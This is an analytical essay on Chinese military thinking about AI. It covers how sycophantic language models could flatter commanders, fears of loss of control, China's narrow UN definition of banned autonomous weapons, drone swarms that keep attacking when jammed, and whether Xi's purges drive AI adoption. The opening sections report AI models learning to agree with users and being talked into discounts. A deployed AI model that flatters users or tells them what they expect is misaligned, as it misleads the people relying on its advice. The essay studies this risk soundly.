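The author blamed the way developers train these systems. Typically, a language model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. Another program learns from many thousands of these choices to predict which answers people prefer, and the developers adjust the model until that program scores its answers highly. People often choose the answer that agrees with them, especially when they can't easily check it, so the model learns to agree.

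Even a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose people choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good, which makes the odds 1.5 to 1. In an idealised calculation, a model that used to give both answers equally often ends up favouring the agreeable one by those odds raised to a power, which is higher the further developers let the model move from its original behaviour. If the power is ten, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the model agrees with its user 98% of the time.

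The PLA Daily writer feared that a flattering AI system would trap a commander in an "information cocoon" by reinforcing his prejudices and endorsing choices he had already made. *AI Sycophancy* (Li, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small shop that the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run for employees in 2025. Customers talked Claude into giving discounts, and the shop lost money.

Suppose a commander's guesses about the enemy's plans are right 60% of the time. An honest analyst agrees with 80% of his correct guesses and 20% of his wrong ones, so the analyst's agreement raises the chance that the commander is right to 86%. A flattering system that agrees with 98% of his correct guesses and 90% of his wrong ones raises it only to 62%. A commander who trusts the system's agreement as much as the analyst's will be far too confident.

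Software that plays the enemy or judges who won a war game may also favor the result a planner expects. If he mentions that he expects a landing to succeed, the software may play the enemy too timidly. People have also skewed war games without computers. When the Japanese navy rehearsed the battle of Midway in 1942, the admiral in charge reportedly reduced the number of American bomb hits from nine to three and later returned a sunken aircraft carrier to the game.

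Sputnik Arabic (2026), a Russian state outlet, relayed more of the Hong Kong newspaper's report, including the proposed remedies. For sensitive tasks, the software should show its assumptions, the evidence against its conclusion, other possible scenarios and the level of risk. People should review its answers, and different models should check one another. These precautions are reasonable, but models that all learned from human approval may share the same fault, and the person reviewing an answer may be the same person it flatters.

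The obvious comparison is with a frightened staff officer who tells his general that a bad plan is brilliant. Neither Liu nor Sputnik makes this comparison in the article. Outside China, the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men*, about Jonathan Kwik's research on sycophantic military AI, makes it in the title.

The comparison is partly right, since the superior's approval shapes what he hears in both cases. But the officer usually knows that the plan is bad and keeps quiet to protect his career, a motive the model lacks. A less frightening general might get the truth from the officer but would presumably still get flattering answers from the model. The model is also easier to test, because an inspector can give it the same intelligence file twice, noting first that the general expects an attack from the north and then that he expects one from the south, and see whether its answer changes. The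 two kinds of flattery can also combine, if the officer tells the model what the general believes before asking for its assessment.

### Could a machine fail the Party?

A machine could satisfy its operator and commander and still fail the Party by drawing it into a war its leaders didn't want. Takagi found writers who feared that military operations would outpace political decision-makers and that a crisis would escalate before leaders could stop it. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought AI and related technologies could make pre-emptive strikes and arms races more likely. Some also saw a danger in nuclear command or early-warning systems that use algorithms nobody can explain. For example, an early-warning program might mistake a space launch for an attack, and the other side's program might then treat the resulting alert as preparation for one.

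The Chinese government also warns publicly about machines getting out of control, though partly to criticise the United States. In March 2026, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin answered a question about the American armed forces by objecting to giving algorithms power over life and death.

These writers fear accidents, not a machine that refuses the Party's orders as Xu Qinxian did. Bresnick groups their doubts about trustworthiness under explainability, controllability, reliability, robustness, predictability and bias, and his example of bias concerns image recognition. One writer worried that people might not be able to control AI completely and that this could endanger society, which is the closest any of them comes to a political fear. They treat unexplainable, unpredictable or uncontrollable behavior in a machine as an engineering problem, although the same behavior in an officer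 would concern his political commissar.

Neither survey looked specifically for political reliability, so Chinese officers may discuss it elsewhere. But in a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Lim says that Chinese military newspapers write a lot about distorted or falsified data yet hardly ever connect it with the purges, which give officers a reason to hide the truth.

Civilian officials treat language models as a political risk. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent withdrew a chatbot called BabyQ after it reportedly answered "no" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Rules issued in 2023 require generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or pictures, to uphold "core socialist values". But the rules cover services offered to the public, so they would not apply to a model that the army uses only internally.

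In *基于 AI“情绪价值”功能风险审视的高校网络思政治理* (2026), Peking University officials Jiang Guangxue and Zheng Fangyuan worry about students who confide in chatbots designed to please them. They regard this as a challenge to the university's political education and want specialised models under Chinese control. Their concern is ideological, whereas PLA Daily presents a chatbot that flatters a general as an operational problem.

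Other Chinese writers worry about AI's effect on public opinion. An article in the magazine Digital Economy (2026) lists ideological infiltration and poisoned data among the dangers of generative AI, and warns that false stories can return to the models as training data. Jia and Wang argued in 2025 that states could use generative AI against each other's populations and pollute information for a long time. The army's media similarly worry about the army's reputation. Global Times' *PLA media exposes AI-generated military disinformation with online accounts penalized* (2026) reports that, on the same day as the sycophancy warning, an army media account exposed AI-made stories about the military. These discussions are about what civilians read and believe, and don't cover the software that would control weapons or advise commanders.

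Military models might become less useful if the Party did extend its ideological rules to them. Suppose developers trained a model to repeat the official line on Taiwan, and planners then asked it how the islanders would receive a Chinese landing. It might predict a welcome. That answer would match the Party's views rather than the user's, but it would still mislead the commander.

### Remedies and their limits

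Chinese writers have suggested ways to reduce most of these risks, but they also see problems with many of them.

| Proposal | Intended to prevent | Writers' doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Test each component, then the whole system | Malfunction | No test can cover every situation in a future war; tests are expensive and can be dangerous; common standards are lacking |
| Simulate battles, get more out of small data sets and work with commercial firms | Shortage of training data | Simulated battles and exercises may differ too much from real ones |
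| Build networks that trust no user or device automatically, and keep tamper-resistant records | Intrusion and altered data | The army may not know that an enemy is already inside |
| Keep a human in the loop | Loss of control and unlawful killing | People may rely on the machine too much or decide too slowly |
| Restrict where the army uses AI | Accidents with systems it can't fully control | Rivals who accept the risk may pull ahead |

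A human veto is useful only if the commander is likely to use it. In May 2021 a writer in PLA Daily called decisions that rest on a commander's experience alone dull and slow. A commander who believes this will be reluctant to overrule the software, even when he can see from experience that something is wrong.

Neither Takagi nor Bresnick lists an off switch among the proposals, which is odd because writers in both surveys fear losing control. Poor communications may be part of the explanation. Writers in Bresnick's survey expect jamming to disrupt the links to drones, and underwater vehicles can barely communicate over long distances. Some writers therefore want better networks, but others want more autonomy, which would make the machines harder to stop.

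Competition gives the army a reason to accept such risks. In May 2020, a PLA Daily writer described a prisoner's dilemma in which every great power would be safer if all held back, but none dares to fall behind.

Takagi found a more hopeful writer, who thought AI might create new forms of war in which many of today's problems no longer mattered. The writer compared this to London in the early twentieth century, which had no good way to deal with the manure from the 300,000 horses on its streets until the motor car replaced them. The comparison doesn't answer the fears about AI itself, because poisoned data and unexplained advice come with the new technology, while the manure came from the old one.

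## Do China's weapons and diplomacy match what its military writers say?

Chinese military writers seldom mention off switches, but Chinese diplomats have made them central to their position at the United Nations. The diplomats propose banning autonomous weapons that nobody can stop, but the proposal is so narrow that it may not cover any weapon China or anyone else is building.

### Five conditions for a ban

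Chinese diplomats presented their definition to a UN group of experts in April 2018 and set it out again in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). An "unacceptable" weapon has these characteristics:

1. It carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
2. No human intervenes in its task or controls it at any point.
3. Nobody can end the operation once it has started.
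4. It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
5. It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities further than people expected.

The paper suggests that states could ban weapons with all five, as they banned blinding lasers. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) points out that a weapon lacking any one of them would fall outside the ban.

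The radar-hunting munition, for example, meets the first two conditions. But it attacks only radars, so it isn't indiscriminate, and its software doesn't change during flight. It would be legal under the Chinese proposal even if it were built with no way to call it back. A machine that killed everyone it encountered and could not be stopped would also be legal, provided its software never changed.

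That second machine would break the laws of war anyway, which require armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Kania (2020) made this point about the fourth condition in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, and also doubted that any armed forces wanted a weapon they could not stop. She thought the definition let China appear to support a ban while it kept developing many kinds of autonomous weapon.

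The working paper also describes "acceptable" weapons, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time. Each country decides for itself how to regulate them. Some weapons fit neither this category nor the "unacceptable" one. A drone that keeps hunting for tanks after the enemy jams its radio link isn't acceptable, because people can no longer suspend it, but it isn't unacceptable either, because it attacks only tanks.

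The paper is also inconsistent about reconnaissance. It counts observation as a link in the "killing chain", the sequence that leads to an attack, but says that reconnaissance drones raise no humanitarian concern because their autonomy lies outside that chain. A drone that finds a target for a missile seems to be part of the chain under the first claim but not under the second.

China's diplomats defend a narrow ban by arguing that a weapon with some autonomous functions need not kill indiscriminately, and that a general ban could deprive countries of legitimate defences. Ships' missile defences are one example. Other military powers are no keener to accept limits. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that the United States and Russia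 voted against and China abstained. China had also abstained the year before, although its diplomats say they would support a binding treaty once conditions are ripe.

China's position may have moved a little since. At a conference in Geneva that November, China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage. The conference gave experts two years to draft an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). In its *Working paper* (2025), China had called the convention behind these talks a crucial platform. The convention's members decide by consensus, so China could still block the text at the end of the two years, even if it was open to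 a protocol in November.

### Statements in Lima and Beijing

Xi Jinping has made one joint promise with an American president about AI and weapons. In Lima in November 2024, he and Joe Biden "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the same point appeared in the official Chinese summary. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had stated this (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

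The promise did not require Biden or Xi to change anything he was known to be doing. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported Sullivan as saying that it did not arise from any fear that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. The readout does not mention inspections. The promise covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a leader who decided to launch because early-warning software wrongly reported an attack would not be breaking it.

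Xi's promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control also serves his own interests. The Chairman Responsibility System gives him final authority over the military, so he has as much reason to keep that decision from a machine as from a general. A government that only wanted to look responsible would have made the same promise, so the promise is weak evidence of his motives.

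The defence ministry's statement of 11 March 2026 was more clearly aimed at the United States. A reporter asked the ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and about American forces' heavy use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that people must remain in charge of military AI. He warned that unrestricted use could lead to "technological runaway" and make the disaster in the film The Terminator come true. He also objected to letting AI influence decisions about war "excessively", which presumably means that some influence is acceptable.

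China's Ministry of National Defense issued *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI* in Chinese and English, and the English version goes further. It adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control," while the Chinese text, as the Chinese news site QQ carried it, has only the general principle that people should lead. The state news agency Xinhua put the stronger promise in the first sentence of its English report, which appeared in China Daily as *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). A translator may simply have spelled out what he thought Jiang meant, but Chinese readers of the QQ text did not see the explicit promise made to foreign readers.

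Chinese officials had made Jiang's complaint before. In December 2021, China's arms control ambassador, Li Song, urged great powers in particular to show restraint and opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post. Jiang used nearly the same wording more than four years later. Chinese officials have evidently held this position steadily, and they have found it useful against the United States throughout that time.

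### Everything except the order to fire

The best-known Chinese system that keeps a person at the trigger comes from Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer. Defense One's *New products show China’s quest to automate battle*, published in March 2025, describes its Intelligent Precision Strike System, which had recently taken part in a PLA exercise. The system works roughly like this:

1. It sends out drones.
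2. It combines their data into a live model of the battlefield and tracks targets.
3. It draws up a plan of attack and passes firing information to the weapons.
4. A person gives the command to fire.
5. It carries out follow-up strikes.

According to a video Norinco showed at the Zhuhai air show, the system does almost all of this autonomously, except for giving the commands to fire. That makes it a human-in-the-loop weapon, at least for the first strike. It isn't clear whether someone must give a new command for each follow-up strike or the first command covers them all. The video was an advertisement, and a customer would have to test how much the system can do when an enemy is hiding from the drones or shooting them down.

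If the video is accurate, the system only partly matches the recommendations in PLA Daily's New Year's Eve article. Norinco's customer makes the final decision, as the article recommends, but the machine also does the planning, which the article says people should do.

### What the army asks companies to build

Norinco's video shows what the company hopes to sell. The best public evidence of what the army wants to buy is in *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026), a CSET report on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In a request for proposals, a buyer describes what it needs and invites companies to bid. Probasco and colleagues used keywords and a language model to pick out the requests, translated them with the model, and then read a large share themselves.

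Many of the requests are for software that helps people make decisions. The PLA asked for programs that predict unrest and political tension from news and social media, and others that recognise ships, submarines, satellites and camouflaged soldiers. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want decision-support systems partly because it doubts its officers' judgment. They also presented their findings in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay.

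American doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find the target, fix its location and identity, track it, choose a weapon and a time, engage it, and assess the damage. Most of the targeting requests covered the first three steps, and a few covered damage assessment. The Chinese military seems to be automating the search for targets while leaving the shooting to people.

But the requests would probably look the same if the PLA were automating the shooting too. The collection contains no classified documents and no orders for major weapons, and the report mostly leaves out robots and autonomous vehicles, which the researchers plan to cover later. Most of the contracts were small, often with only three to six months to deliver, which suggests they were for prototypes. The requests also don't show whether anything worked or the PLA adopted it. Other researchers can't easily check the findings,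 because the requests are no longer online and the report doesn't cite them individually.

Some of the requests concern people's behaviour. One was for a way to score personnel by the number and severity of the dangerous websites they had signed up to. Others were for tools to recover deleted data from phones, detect gambling through payment records and spot the use of software that gets around China's internet controls. Probasco and colleagues can't tell whether the army meant to watch its own soldiers or other people. If it meant its soldiers, it was buying AI to help political commissars as well as staff officers.

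The PLA also asked for advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. A regime that feared hidden faults in its machines would probably insist on Chinese-made chips. Either the PLA worries less about such faults than the theory suggests, or it wants the better chips badly enough to take the risk.

### One operator and 96 drones

Drone swarms cast more doubt on the idea that a person decides. In March 2026, Chinese state television showed the Atlas system, whose vehicles carry the logo of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). Zee News' *China unveils swarm drone launcher, can fire 96 deep-strike drones* relays claims that each launch vehicle holds 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, and that one operator in a command vehicle can manage 96. In a test with three similar targets, the system reportedly identified the command target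 by itself, and its drones then hit it.

If two vehicles launched drones at once, a new drone would launch every second and a half, and the operator could hardly approve a separate target for each. He might instead approve one target for the whole swarm, or an area in which it may attack, and then watch. The published accounts don't mention any approval between the system's choice of target and the launch.

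Il Giornale's *200 droni, 1 soldato* describes a larger swarm that state television showed in January 2026. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology said that one soldier could supervise more than 200 drones, which divide scouting, jamming and striking among themselves. If the enemy jams their communications, the drones switch to an autonomous mode, keep searching for targets and can guide circling munitions. The operator can't then intervene, so whether he has any part in an attack depends on what he approved before he lost contact.

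Ground robots are harder to assess. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* mentions unmanned ground vehicles at the September 2025 parade in Beijing. The CSET collection includes requests for robotic dogs, though these are for surveillance. As Kania noted in 2020, nobody can tell by looking at a machine whether it is autonomous or remotely controlled.

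| System | What its makers or state media claim it does | Where the person is |
|---|---|---|
| Norinco's strike system | Finds and tracks targets, plans the attack | Must approve the order to fire; unclear for follow-up strikes |
| Atlas swarm | Picks the target, launches and coordinates up to 96 drones | Can presumably intervene; no mention of separate approval |
| University swarm, in contact | More than 200 drones divide up the tasks | Watches and can presumably intervene |
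| University swarm, jammed | Keeps searching and guides munitions | Absent until contact returns |
| Ground vehicles in the 2025 parade | Nothing about how they would fire | Unknown |

The claims range from keeping humans in the loop to leaving them out of it. The jammed swarm, if it attacks without prior approval, is close to what the minority of PLA Daily writers predicted in 2019. It also falls into the gap in China's definition, because people cannot suspend it whenever they choose, yet it meets too few of the five conditions for a ban.

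CETC's engineers are working on the fifth of those conditions. In September 2026 a CETC institute listed autonomous learning and evolution among the five abilities that a good swarm needs, according to Global Times' *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. It described fully autonomous evolution during operations as a goal not yet reached. China's diplomats treat a weapon's unexpected evolution as a sign that it is unacceptable, while a state company advertises evolution as progress. The two positions are formally compatible, because China's proposal would ban a swarm that learned in flight only if it also met the other four conditions.

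### Why keep a person at the trigger?

China may keep the decision to fire with people because the Party wants control, because the machines aren't good enough yet, or because human control looks good abroad.

Diplomacy explains the official statements well. The definition requires China to give up almost nothing, Jiang was answering a question about American conduct, and the strongest promise was in English. Diplomacy is a weaker explanation for Norinco's mention of a human command, because the company was addressing customers at an air show, some of whom would have been impressed by full autonomy. In 2019 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, complained that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy". If Chinese firms advertise full autonomy when it suits them, Norinco probably had a reason other than diplomacy to mention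 the human command.

One simple explanation for what the machines do is that the technology is immature. It makes sense to automate searching before firing, because a drone sent to the wrong place can fly back but a shell can't. CETC's institute admitted that swarms still struggle to recognise small targets against a cluttered background and to invent new tactics against an opponent. The company might stress these problems to get more research money, but it has a stronger interest in making its product sound ready. A Chinese paper published by the Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organisation, described autonomous attack as usually the last option because the weapons had little intelligence. It predicted that fighting between autonomous weapons would become commonplace once they improved.

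Political control has the least direct evidence. The Party has a motive for it, but no published account of these weapons mentions a commissar, a Party committee or a rule about who may give the order to fire. The strongest evidence is still the AI commander confined to a laboratory in Shijiazhuang, but the political explanation for confining it came from a journalist. It is also odd that a Party so concerned with control would show on television a swarm that keeps fighting when out of contact.

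The political explanation for why the Party keeps people at the trigger also has to assume that it fears a malfunctioning machine more than a disobedient officer. People can refuse orders, as a general did in 1989. The assumption could be true in a war against a foreign enemy, when few soldiers are likely to refuse, but false when the army faces a crowd in Beijing.

The Party's distrust may matter more in deciding who can approve an attack than in deciding whether a human must approve it. An army can require human approval without letting junior officers give it. In November 2026, writers in PLA Daily complained that drone warfare was too fast for the chain of command and pointed to Delta, the Ukrainian army's system for sharing battlefield information. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that American analysts doubted the Party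 would let officers decide for themselves.

Ordinary military habit could also explain much of this. Commanders everywhere want to choose when to open fire, since an early shot can give away an ambush or hit friendly troops. Norinco's customers would probably want that choice even if the software never made a mistake and the Party trusted everyone.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

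Better software should help to show whether China keeps human operators because the technology is immature or because the Party wants political control. Suppose an operator takes ten seconds to check a target and catches every mistake. If the software is wrong about one target in 20, he spends a little over three minutes checking for each mistake he catches. If it is wrong about one in 1,000, he spends nearly three hours. An army that keeps him only to catch mistakes should therefore remove him as the software improves, starting with jobs like missile defence where the delay is most dangerous. If the Party keeps him for political reasons, he should stay however accurate the software becomes.

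Where approval happens would also be evidence of its purpose. If the purpose is accuracy, the army should give the job to whoever has the best view of the target, often someone near the front. If it is political control, a higher headquarters should hold the authority, or a commissar should share it, even when that makes the weapon slower. A drone unit's operating manual would probably settle this. In 2020 Kania knew of no Chinese counterpart to the Pentagon's published directive on autonomous weapons, so outsiders can't look up the rule.

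One could test the diplomatic explanation by comparing the weapons China shows foreigners with those it keeps secret. If human approval is mainly for show, it should appear in brochures and speeches but not in exercises that outsiders aren't expected to see. It should also weaken if the UN talks collapse or Chinese officials no longer see any advantage in criticising American conduct.

How a drone responds to jamming is evidence of the Party's priorities that an army can't easily fake. If the Party values control above all, a drone that loses contact should fly home or shut down, but the university's swarm reportedly keeps hunting for targets. It would be useful to know whether the army has bought drones that do the same, and whether it would let the units that guard Beijing use them.

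## Is Xi Jinping turning to AI because he distrusts his officers?

Xi Jinping has removed more than half of the PLA's most senior generals, while the PLA has been asking companies for software that could do some of a general's work. According to the substitution thesis, Chinese leaders want AI to make up for officers they judge incompetent or unreliable. Xi clearly distrusts many of his officers, and the PLA clearly wants the software, but there is much less evidence that he wants it because he distrusts them.

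### Two men left on the commission

The Central Military Commission that took office in 2022 had seven members, Xi and six generals. Five of the generals have since fallen.

| General | Last post | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Last appeared in public in August 2023; the Party expelled him in June 2024 |
| Miao Hua | Director of the Political Work Department | Lost his duties in November 2024; the Party expelled him in October 2025 |
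| He Weidong | Vice chairman of the commission | The Party expelled him in October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice chairman of the commission | Investigation announced on 24 January 2026; the Party expelled him in September |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Investigation announced on 24 January 2026; the Party expelled him in September |

Most of these dates appear in The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026). According to a Japanese analysis, HeadTopics' *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ*, Miao's department, which handles senior appointments, still had no permanent director two years after his suspension.

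Zhang Youxia had long seemed to be Xi's closest ally in the army. When the defence ministry announced the investigation, a PLA Daily editorial accused him and Liu of seriously trampling on the Chairman Responsibility System, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (2026). On 28 August the national legislature removed them from the state commission, leaving it with two active members, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The Politburo expelled them from the Party on 21 September and sent their cases to military prosecutors.

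The official notice, Xinhua's *张又侠、刘振立严重违纪违法被开除党籍军籍* (2026), accused Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli of forming cliques, taking huge sums to help people win promotion, and neglecting their duty to enforce Party discipline. It also called them "disloyal and dishonest to the party", in the translation carried by The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). The notice gave no examples of what they had done.

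Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the commission, spent his career investigating breaches of discipline and, Lim notes, has never commanded troops in the field. In August Lim argued that Xi could refill the commission at a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee. In Lim's view, Xi's failure to do so suggested that he either accepted the damage to the army's readiness in exchange for political reliability or thought the commission had become largely ceremonial.

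The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October 2026. It promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo but named nobody new to the commission, according to ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026). It also confirmed the expulsion of 33 people from the Party, including 24 full members of the Central Committee and nine alternates, as Caixin's *五中全会人事调整一览* (2026) reported. A 34th kept his Party membership but lost his posts. HeadTopics counts 16 soldiers among the 34, and eight people from state arms manufacturers. One of the soldiers, Zhong Shaojun, had worked for Xi as a secretary since the 2000s.

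Xi therefore did not take the opportunity that Lim described. Even the current defence minister did not get a seat on the commission. Unless the Central Committee holds an extra meeting, the commission will probably still have two members at the army's centenary in August 2027.

Lower down, Xi seems to be filling posts. UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China's plenum*, relaying the South China Morning Post, describes nine generals who wore regional command badges at the October meeting, some apparently in new jobs. Beijing has announced none of these appointments, and some may be temporary. Still, Xi would have less reason to look for new regional commanders if he wanted machines to run his army.

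The purge has also continued. The *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) said that the leadership had removed "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military". Within three weeks, four more major generals had left the legislature, according to Okezone's *China Luncurkan Fase Baru Kampanye Antikorupsi* (2026), an Indonesian report that relies on a Nepali outlet. The report says their departure led to speculation that they were also under investigation.

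### Disloyal or just not very good?

A ruler can distrust his generals because they might disobey him or because they might lose a war. Xi's purges seem to be mainly about disobedience. In the podcast *Is China's military as strong as it looks?* (Culver, Czin and Hass 2026), the former CIA analyst John Culver says that Xi wants an army completely subordinate to him. He cites a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found that Xi had dismissed 53% of his three-star and four-star officers. Culver believes Xi drew a lesson from the Arab Spring, when armies in Egypt and elsewhere put their own interests above those of their political leaders.

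Culver calls corruption "more of a rationale than an actual reason" for the dismissals. His colleague Jonathan Czin, who also worked at the CIA, thinks Xi sees corruption itself as disloyal, because it shows that an officer has interests of his own. Czin says nearly everyone in the army was once corrupt, so the Party can find a case against any officer it wants to remove.

Other explanations concern competence. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, notes that official newspapers also accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of damaging the army's ability to fight and delaying its 2027 modernisation goals. Some outside analysts accept that Xi saw them as obstacles to those goals, while others think they had become too powerful. Tirk suspects both motives played a part. Culver stresses that he has no direct knowledge of what happened, and the same caution applies to everyone else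 explaining these dismissals from abroad.

Decision-support software can help with an officer's competence but not his loyalty. It may warn a loyal general that his tanks will run out of fuel on the third day of a badly planned offensive, but it can also help a capable general choose routes into the capital for a coup. It would not have changed Xu Qinxian's decision in 1989, because he understood his orders and refused to carry them out.

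The two kinds of distrust may still be connected. Lim describes Zhang Youxia and Liu as the last men at the top of the army with substantial operational experience. If Xi removed them for disloyalty, he also made his high command less experienced, and he may want software to help it. In this version of the thesis, Zhang Youxia was a good general, and Xi turned to AI to make up for the loss of his experience.

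### What the procurement documents can't show

The best-known statement of the thesis is *China's AI Arsenal*, an essay by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul published in Foreign Affairs on 2 March 2026. Drawing on their study of the PLA's procurement requests, they wrote that China's political and military leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command" and fear that it will not keep up in a fast-moving war. They argued that decision-support systems could help these leaders overcome their army's lack of battlefield experience, but warned that the PLA might be tempted to use the systems as alternatives to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps".

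The requests are good evidence of what the PLA wanted to buy, but they reveal little about why, because a purchasing office has no reason to mention doubts about its generals' competence when it asks for planning software. The essay quotes no Chinese leader or document on the motive and doesn't mention the purges. The weakness it describes is inexperience, so it is chiefly about competence.

Its claim about substitution is also cautious. It warns that the PLA "may be tempted", without claiming that anyone has planned it. The Decoder's summary loses some of this caution, listing among its key points that the systems "are meant to compensate" for the officers' limited combat experience.

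There is separate evidence that Chinese leaders doubt their commanders' ability. Since about 2015, Chinese military newspapers have used the slogan "five incapables" for commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Decision-support software could in principle help with all five. But the newspapers used the slogan mostly to demand better training, and it appeared well before the present purges.

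The timing also counts against a simple link between the purges and AI. Xi told the army to speed up its use of AI in 2017, six years before Li Shangfu disappeared. The requests in the longer report by Probasco and colleagues date from 2023 and 2024, before the Party expelled He Weidong or announced its investigation of Zhang Youxia. The purges therefore can't have started the AI programme, though they may have made parts of it more urgent. If they did, requests for software that plans operations should have grown faster after January 2026 than requests for software that recognises ships.

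### Can a newspaper reject Xi's policy?

Lim has two objections to the idea that AI can make up for the missing officers. First, PLA Daily rarely supports it and keeps insisting that human commanders must have the final say. Lim concludes that if AI is taking over from weakened commanders, it is doing so against the army's stated position. Second, Lim sees a contradiction in a leadership that removes its experienced commanders while its newspaper calls such people irreplaceable.

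This is useful evidence against the claim that the PLA has adopted substitution as a doctrine. It is weaker evidence of resistance to Xi, because PLA Daily belongs to the commission he chairs. He could have its editors prepare officers for a smaller role. He may not want to reduce their role, or he may see no point in insulting them in the military's newspaper.

AI could also replace commanders' judgment while leaving them the final decision, in which case PLA Daily could still truthfully report that the commander had decided. For example, a general who has risen quickly because the men above him disappeared might receive three ranked plans for an operation from the software. He has never commanded anything so large and has no good reason to prefer the second plan, so he approves the first, and he does the same the next day.

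The contradiction is weaker for the same reason. The articles that Lim counted don't require the human commander to be experienced, so a newly promoted general meets the condition just as Zhang Youxia did.

### Frightened officers and false reports

Lim's other objection concerns the information that the software would use. It runs as follows:

1. Officers watch their superiors disappear and become afraid to report bad news.
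2. They exaggerate how ready their units are and how well their exercises went.
3. Decision-support systems take in these reports.
4. The systems give bad advice, which looks more reliable because a computer produced it.

Suppose a plan for a landing requires 600 working amphibious vehicles. Ten brigades have 80 each, and 70% of them work, so the army has 560. If every brigade reports that 90% work, the software will count 720 and show a surplus of 120 when the general is actually 40 short.

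A uniform exaggeration like this would be fairly easy to correct. Inspectors could check two or three brigades, and the software could lower the other figures to match. But officers are unlikely to exaggerate equally. One brigade might honestly report that 75% of its vehicles work, while a neglected brigade reports 95% when only half of its vehicles do. The software would then choose the worse brigade to land first. An experienced general might know that the second brigade's commander always exaggerates, but that general may be one of the officers Xi has removed.

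False reports can also do damage earlier, while developers are building the system. If units fake the results of their exercises, a model trained on those results may rate a poor tactic as effective and recommend it even to a commander whose own reports are honest.

Lim looked for this worry in PLA Daily and found only parts of it. About 340 of the articles Lim collected linked AI to data quality or related matters.

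| PLA Daily articles | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Linking AI with data quality, training data or data governance | 9 in 2018; 77 in 2025 | 71 in the first half of 2026 |
| Mentioning data fabrication | 6 in 2025 | 24 in the first half of 2026 |
| Linking the purges to bad data for military AI | None | None |

Mentions of fabrication appeared at eight times the previous year's rate. Part of the increase may have come from the army's newspaper repeating the message of disciplinary rules that the commission issued at the end of 2025 against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The rules matter more than the count because they show that the leadership knows its officers submit false reports.

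More than a hundred articles discussed AI and data integrity together, but none said that fear of the purges might lead officers to lie and so corrupt the data. Lim tried several combinations of search terms, and the results concerned civilian statistics, enemy interference or technical faults. A keyword search could have missed a writer who made the point through a historical comparison, but open discussion would have been hard to miss.

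Lim acknowledges that Chinese officers may be silent because they haven't seen the connection, or because they can't say that the chairman's campaign encourages lying. The second seems more likely, since they already write about faulty data and false reports and need only connect the two. Lim thinks the result is bad either way, because officers can't work on a problem in their own press if they can't name it there. They could still work on it in classified reports, but the superiors who read those may be just as frightened.

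The argument is a little older outside China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy*, published in March 2025, warned that Chinese military AI might learn from politically filtered intelligence and overestimate China's strength. Lim adds the search of PLA Daily and names the purges as a cause. Neither gives an example of a Chinese system that gave bad advice because an officer deliberately gave it false information, so the argument remains a prediction.

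The purges' effect on honesty is also uncertain. Officers who buy their promotions have plenty to hide, and removing them might improve some reports. But if a colonel loses his job for admitting that half his vehicles don't work, other officers will learn to hide such problems.

### Why a sonar is harder to frighten

Lim doesn't expect false reporting to harm every kind of military AI. A program that tracks submarines learns mostly from sonar recordings, and one that recognises ships learns from images. A commander who exaggerates his unit's readiness doesn't change that data. The systems most at risk use reports that people write, such as personnel files, supply figures and assessments of readiness.

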